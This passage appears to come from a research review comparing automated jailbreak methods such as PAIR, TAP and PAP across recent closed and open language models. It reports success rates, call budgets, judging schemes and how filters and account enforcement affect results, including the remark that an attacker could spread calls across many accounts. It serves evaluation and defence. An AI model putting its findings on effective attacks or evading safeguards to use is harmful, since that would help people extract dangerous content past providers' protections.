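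Fang and colleagues note that attacks that sample many independent prompts did much better on GPT-5.1 than attacks that use feedback, with an average success rate of 50.9%, and suggest that feedback helps less against some models. The evidence is thin, because only five attacks use sampling and two of them, with rates of 94% and 90%, are variants of the same attack. The other three averaged about 23%, slightly below the attacks that use feedback.

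The low average for gpt-oss-120b also depends heavily on which attacks are in the collection. Fang and colleagues found it much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.1, and only five of their 30 attacks reached a 20% success rate against it. In a comparison by He and colleagues, who also used GPT-4o as a judge, gpt-oss-120b was generally easier to jailbreak than GPT-5. Within 20 target calls, ReNeLLM succeeded on 83% of requests to gpt-oss-120b and 31% to GPT-5, and the eight CodeAttack templates succeeded on 76% and 33%. TAP was the exception, with 31% on gpt-oss-120b and 50% on GPT-5.

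### Closed models under a call limit

He and colleagues supplemented their 100-call comparison with a smaller, 20-call test on three leading closed models, again using Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker. Tan and colleagues allowed ten calls and used Mixtral 8x7B, a 2023 model, as the attacker. Each group also introduced its own attack, for which the table gives only the results.

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* is the source of the third set of rates and the main source for PAIR on large recent models. Its attackers were Qwen models with their refusals removed. A panel of five models from five companies, including GPT-6 Astra Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged the answers, and an attack counted as a success only if at least four agreed. A dash in the table means the researchers didn't run the attack on that model.

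| Target | Published | Requests | Judge | Target calls allowed | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025 version) | August 2026 | 100 from JailbreakBench | GPT-4o | 20 | – | 50% | – | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | August 2026 | 100 from JailbreakBench | GPT-4o | 20 | – | 12% | – | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2026 | 100 from JailbreakBench | GPT-4o | 20 | – | 43% | – | 46% |
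| GPT-4.1-mini | October 2026 | 100 from AdvBench | HarmBench classifier | 10 | 39% | 67% | 44% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | October 2026 | 100 from AdvBench | HarmBench classifier | 10 | 22% | 62% | 22% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 100 from AdvBench | HarmBench classifier | 10 | 2% | 15% | 4% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026, judged again later | 7,826 (4,346 for PAIR) | Four of five models | 96 for PAIR, 36 for TAP | 7.7% | 8.5% | – | – |
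| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026, judged again later | 7,826 (3,766 for PAIR) | Four of five models | 96 for PAIR, 36 for TAP | 4.7% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Later in 2026 | 7,826 | Four of five models | 36 | – | 8.8% | – | – |

Of the older methods, TAP has worked best on recent models. In Tan and colleagues' test, it beat PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo on all three models, and even on Claude Haiku 5.5 its 13-point lead over PAIR was more than three standard errors. On both Claude models in the first six rows, TAP, which dates from 2023, came within four points of the new attacks, a gap too small to mean much with 100 requests. The new attacks were clearly stronger on GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

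The cheap attacks that outperformed most searches on older models did badly on newer ones. Best-of-N succeeded on 7% of requests to GPT-5, 2% to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% to Claude Sonnet 4.6. CodeAttack's templates succeeded on 33%, 11% and 11%. At ten target calls, Best-of-N averaged 4.3% across the three models and TAP averaged 20.3%. In the earlier test, which used the same requests on five mostly older targets, they averaged 38.4% and 45.2%. He et al. used a stricter judge for the newer models, which lowers both figures but doesn't easily explain why Best-of-N fell so much more than TAP. The advice to skip the search and use typing errors or a famous template seems out of date for closed models, at least with few calls.

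Tests with low call limits understate what a patient attacker could achieve. TAP's average over the three closed models that He and colleagues tested rose from 20.3% at ten calls to 35.0% at 20 and was still climbing. On Claude Haiku 5.5, TAP went from 15% at ten calls to 25% at 40, and Tan and colleagues' own attack went from 19% to 31%. A limit of ten may reduce PAIR's results the most, since PAIR is designed to open 30 separate conversations.

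Weak attacker models also lower the success rates. When Tan and colleagues replaced Mixtral with the older Vicuna-13B, success on the open model Qwen2.5-7B fell from 57% to 37% for PAIR, from 76% to 32% for TAP and from 45% to 25% for AutoDAN-Turbo. Attackers from 2026 would presumably do better than Mixtral. But a 7-billion-parameter attacker got past GPT-5 on half of the requests, far more often than Panfilov and colleagues' capability-gap line would predict for such an unequal pair.

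Both groups also scored the answers with StrongREJECT, and these scores don't always match the success rates. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, He and colleagues counted 43 of TAP's 100 requests as successes, but the average StrongREJECT score over all 100 was 0.584. Even if every success scored a perfect 1, the other 57 must have averaged at least 0.27. A success required the highest of the judge's five grades, so the count probably left out many answers that gave partial help. By StrongREJECT, TAP did better on this model than the new attack, which scored 0.463.

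The 50% on GPT-5 and the 0% on GPT-5.1 are hard to reconcile. OpenAI may have improved the model between the two versions, but the tests also used different requests and different implementations of TAP. Fang and colleagues checked their implementation only on GPT-4o. He and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its highest reasoning effort and cut off its output after 3,072 tokens. If hidden reasoning counted towards that limit, some answers would have been cut off before they contained anything useful, and the true rate would be higher than 50%.

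Success rates for the small models in the table don't apply to larger models in the same families, which Tan and colleagues name as a limitation of their study. TAP succeeded far more often on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite than on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less often on Claude Haiku 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Differences in test conditions make even these comparisons doubtful.

### PAIR on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

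Franco's rates for PAIR come from incomplete runs. PAIR covered 38 of the 55 kinds of request on Opus 4.8, and a software fault stopped the run on Fable 5 after 27. The overall rates for PAIR and TAP therefore cover different sets of requests. A fairer comparison uses only the categories that PAIR finished or very nearly finished. In the five such categories on Opus 4.8, PAIR succeeded on about 8% of requests and TAP on about 9%. In the four on Fable 5, PAIR succeeded on 5.1% and TAP on 3.9%.

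TAP doesn't have the large lead here that it had in Tan and colleagues' ten-call test. The most likely reason is that PAIR could make up to 96 target calls per request, in eight streams of 12 rounds, while TAP ran a smaller search than its inventors used and could make at most 36. Franco didn't run PAIR on Fable 5.1 because it was too expensive.

The judging affects the reported success rate even more than the attack method does. During each attack, a single model scored the answers and decided when to stop, and the panel reviewed only the answers that this model had flagged. For PAIR on Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 15.5% of the flagged answers. The 333 confirmed jailbreaks must therefore have come from about 2,150 flagged answers, so without the panel the reported success rate would have been 49% instead of 7.7%. For TAP on the same model, the panel confirmed 54%, so the rate would have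 been 16% instead of 8.5%.

PAIR stopped searching as soon as the scorer flagged an answer. On roughly 1,800 requests to Opus 4.8, it stopped at an answer that the panel later rejected, so the 7.7% figure is likely too low.

The success rate also depends on how many of the five judges must agree. Franco pooled the results of TAP and PAP, the only two attacks run on all three models. If one vote is enough, the success rate is 10.4% on Opus 4.8, 4.5% on Fable 5 and 9.9% on Fable 5.1. If all five judges must agree, it is 1.4%, 0.8% and 4.1%. Most of the drop from four votes to five comes from one strict judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which confirmed only 20% of the flagged answers, while the other four confirmed between 58% and 67%. The first version of the study, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, used a majority of three judges and reported a success rate of about 11% for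 the strongest attack on Opus 4.8.

No one has checked a large sample of these answers by hand. In a small sample of Fable 5.1 answers with unanimous verdicts, about a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the content.

Fable 5 resisted best at every threshold. TAP's success rate rose from 5.0% on Fable 5 to 8.8% on its successor, Fable 5.1, but this is weaker evidence of a decline in resistance than it looks. Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1 and let that model score its own attempts. Fable 5.1 also returned text to 76% of the attack prompts, compared with 56% for Fable 5, and an empty reply can't count as a jailbreak. Among the prompts that drew a reply, TAP's rate was 12.1% on Fable 5.1 and 9.7% on Fable 5.

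Under PAP, a single persuasive rewrite succeeded on 0.4% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1. The gap remains large when counting only the prompts that drew a reply (0.7% against 9.5%). A somewhat better attacker is unlikely to account for a difference this large. On Fable 5.1, one rewrite without feedback worked nearly as often as TAP's whole search.

### The model and the product around it

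An outsider who attacks a commercial model is usually attacking the model and its added safeguards together. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's documentation, explains that the two names refer to the same model, and that Fable has added classifiers. An attack success rate for Fable 5.1 therefore measures the model and classifiers together, unless the tester reached the model without the classifiers.

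Franco says the study doesn't model production safeguards such as output filters, but the attacks went through a commercial gateway. If the gateway offered Fable in its usual form, the attacks also faced its classifiers. The results on cybersecurity requests are consistent with this, since PAIR succeeded on 18.5% of them with Opus 4.8 and 0.3% with Fable 5. No other category that PAIR attempted on both models shows a comparable drop, and in one of them PAIR succeeded more often against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8.

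Cybersecurity classifiers can't account for most of Fable 5's empty replies, because cybersecurity requests make up only about 9% of the set and 44% of the attack prompts got no reply. The rest may come from other filters, faults in the gateway or the model itself.

The tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 also involved a filter. When He and colleagues ran their new attack, the service blocked 40% of 1,580 calls outright, and each blocked call counted towards the limit of 20. With a simplified version of the attack, it blocked 15%, and the success rate rose from 46% to 57%. The 46% therefore partly reflects the filter, and the same model might give a different result behind a different service.

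Account enforcement is a further protection that none of these studies tested. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes three protections: refusals by the model, classifiers around it, and later detection of misuse. OpenAI also makes GPT-6 Astra more cautious for accounts it considers high-risk. Success rates measured without enforcement may therefore overstate how well PAIR would work for an ordinary customer, though less so for an attacker who spreads the calls over many accounts.

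### The laboratories' own tests

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% and 41% aren't attack success rates in the sense used for PAIR, because a response that isn't a refusal can still be useless. The test also covers only cybersecurity.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company tested the model on jailbreaks from earlier rounds, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The old jailbreaks are a fixed set, so the new rounds are better evidence of robustness. But the attackers are internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't compare them with TAP or repeat the experiment on another company's model.

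Developers' own figures don't always improve from one version to the next. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* quotes OpenAI's documented results on a test built on StrongREJECT, where a higher score means a safer model. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.976 and GPT-5.2 Instant 0.878, so the shortfall from a perfect score grew about fivefold. OpenAI describes this as a regression in some cases involving illicit requests. These scores and Franco's PAP results are good reason not to assume that the newest version of a model is the hardest to jailbreak.

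Anthropic's statements about Fable mostly concern the classifiers and the worst possible failures. Its *Claude Fable 5* calls breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Franco's 685 confirmed TAP jailbreaks on the same model are compatible with these statements, because very few involved cybersecurity and a confirmed jailbreak can be far less serious than a critical one.

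Anthropic set the classifiers for Fable 5.1 cautiously because the model is better at hacking, and accepts that they will block some harmless requests from ordinary users. These classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but trigger more often than Opus 5's.

None of the four independent studies that ran these methods on recent closed models attacked GPT-6, GPT-6.2, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so they give no success rates for PAIR, TAP or AutoDAN-Turbo on the strongest models of late 2026. The studies didn't test AdvPrompter or the gradient-guided AutoDAN on any model. Those two methods normally reach closed models only by transfer, and the newest closed model that Paulus and colleagues attacked this way with AdvPrompter was the June 2023 version of GPT-4.
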